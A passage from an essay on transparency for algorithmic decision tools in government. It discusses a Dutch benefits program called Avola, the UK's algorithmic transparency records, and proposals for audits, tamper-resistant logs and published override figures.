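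de Troya and colleagues then traced a hypothetical failure through the procedure. Avola receives outdated personal data and wrongly indicates that someone is not eligible. The caseworker trusts it because it "implements the law" and refuses the benefit. The person complains, but the city handles the complaint as a single case and does not look for a pattern, so nobody asks the developer to correct the program. An ombudsman who takes up the case receives a document that mentions "legal tests" without describing them. Anyone who wanted to sue would have little evidence of a wider fault.

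The researchers did not observe such a refusal or interview caseworkers, so the study cannot show how often caseworkers accept Avola's results. The documents are still weak, though. The register states that the city assessed the system's effects on fundamental rights and data protection, but does not publish the findings. When the researchers obtained the rights assessment, they found no evidence of violations, but they also found that the city did not track error rates. Asked how it measured errors, the city had answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them.

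That answer undermines the label "decision support", because the city relies on caseworkers to catch Avola's mistakes but does not know how many it makes or how many the caseworkers miss. An outsider who reads the label in the register may assume that somebody has checked this.

Registers can still be useful inside an agency. The study cites earlier research that found they have a disciplinary effect, because staff must take stock of their systems and think about the risks before filling in the form. It also cites Rotterdam's auditors, who could not tell whom their city's register was meant to inform. In the workshops, an employee of an ombudsman said that a register gives "the illusion of explanatory power" and wanted to know how a refusal had affected the citizen. A register is better suited to an auditor, who has the time and authority to ask for the documents behind it.

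### The UK's transparency records

British public bodies publish their entries under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, whose template requires more detail about a system's role than the Dutch entry provided. A department must describe how the tool fits into the decision process, what information it gives the official, what the human decides or reviews, and how people can appeal. If a department answers fully, an outsider can see whether caseworkers receive only a score or also the reasons behind it.

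The records are far from complete. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 had appeared by January 2025, almost a year after the government announced they would be mandatory for central departments. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) write in *The Inscrutable Code?* that British government had used at least 55 automated systems, many of which are not well understood. Their examples include a tool that predicts which social housing tenants will fail to pay rent and another that helps determine where prisoners serve their sentences.

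Dividing 33 by 55 would not give a completion rate, because the 55 come from a list that covers a different set of bodies and tools, and no one knows how many systems exist. The list is kept by a charity, the Public Law Project, and it is telling that people outside government had to compile it. The standard mainly covers tools with a significant influence on decisions that affect the public, so a department that considers its tool a minor aid may publish nothing.

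### Is a stated role worth anything?

A fair objection to notices, records and registers is that they all repeat the agency's own description of the system's role. A department that calls its score advisory in court will also call it advisory in the notice and the register. Publication may even make that description more persuasive, because readers assume that somebody has checked an official record.

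The objection is strong against vague statements but much weaker against statements that evidence could show to be false. Nobody could prove that a tool does not "support" caseworkers, since even a tool they always obey supports them in some sense. But suppose an agency declares that "a caseworker reads the file before every refusal". An auditor checks the logs for a random sample of 200 refusals and finds that nobody opened the file in 60 of them. That is 30% of the sample, and allowing for chance, the share among all refusals is probably between 24% and 36%. The statement is false, and the agency cannot defend it by pointing to the caseworkers' formal authority.

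This reply works only if someone outside the agency can see the logs. A claimant usually sees one entry at most, which may show that nobody opened her file but not whether this was an exception. An agency can also leave inconvenient fields out of its logs or alter the logs later. The software should therefore create entries automatically and keep the original when someone corrects an entry. An auditor should be able to choose which entries to examine.

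Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards propose using audits of algorithms in judicial review. British public bodies facing judicial review already have a duty of candour, which means they must be open with the judge about the relevant facts. Audits would reinforce this duty by giving courts more information about the system and its data. The two scholars would also require an impact assessment before government uses a system. An audit could help a single claimant expose a problem that affects thousands, though it would come late for those who never went to court.

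Agencies have an incentive to keep their statements vague, so the law should specify what they must disclose. For Avola, the city could publish three figures each year: how many results the program produced, how many times caseworkers opened the file before accepting a result, and how many results they changed. The last figure would need to be read with the same caution as any override rate. An auditor could tell from the second whether "the caseworker decides" describes what happens in the office.
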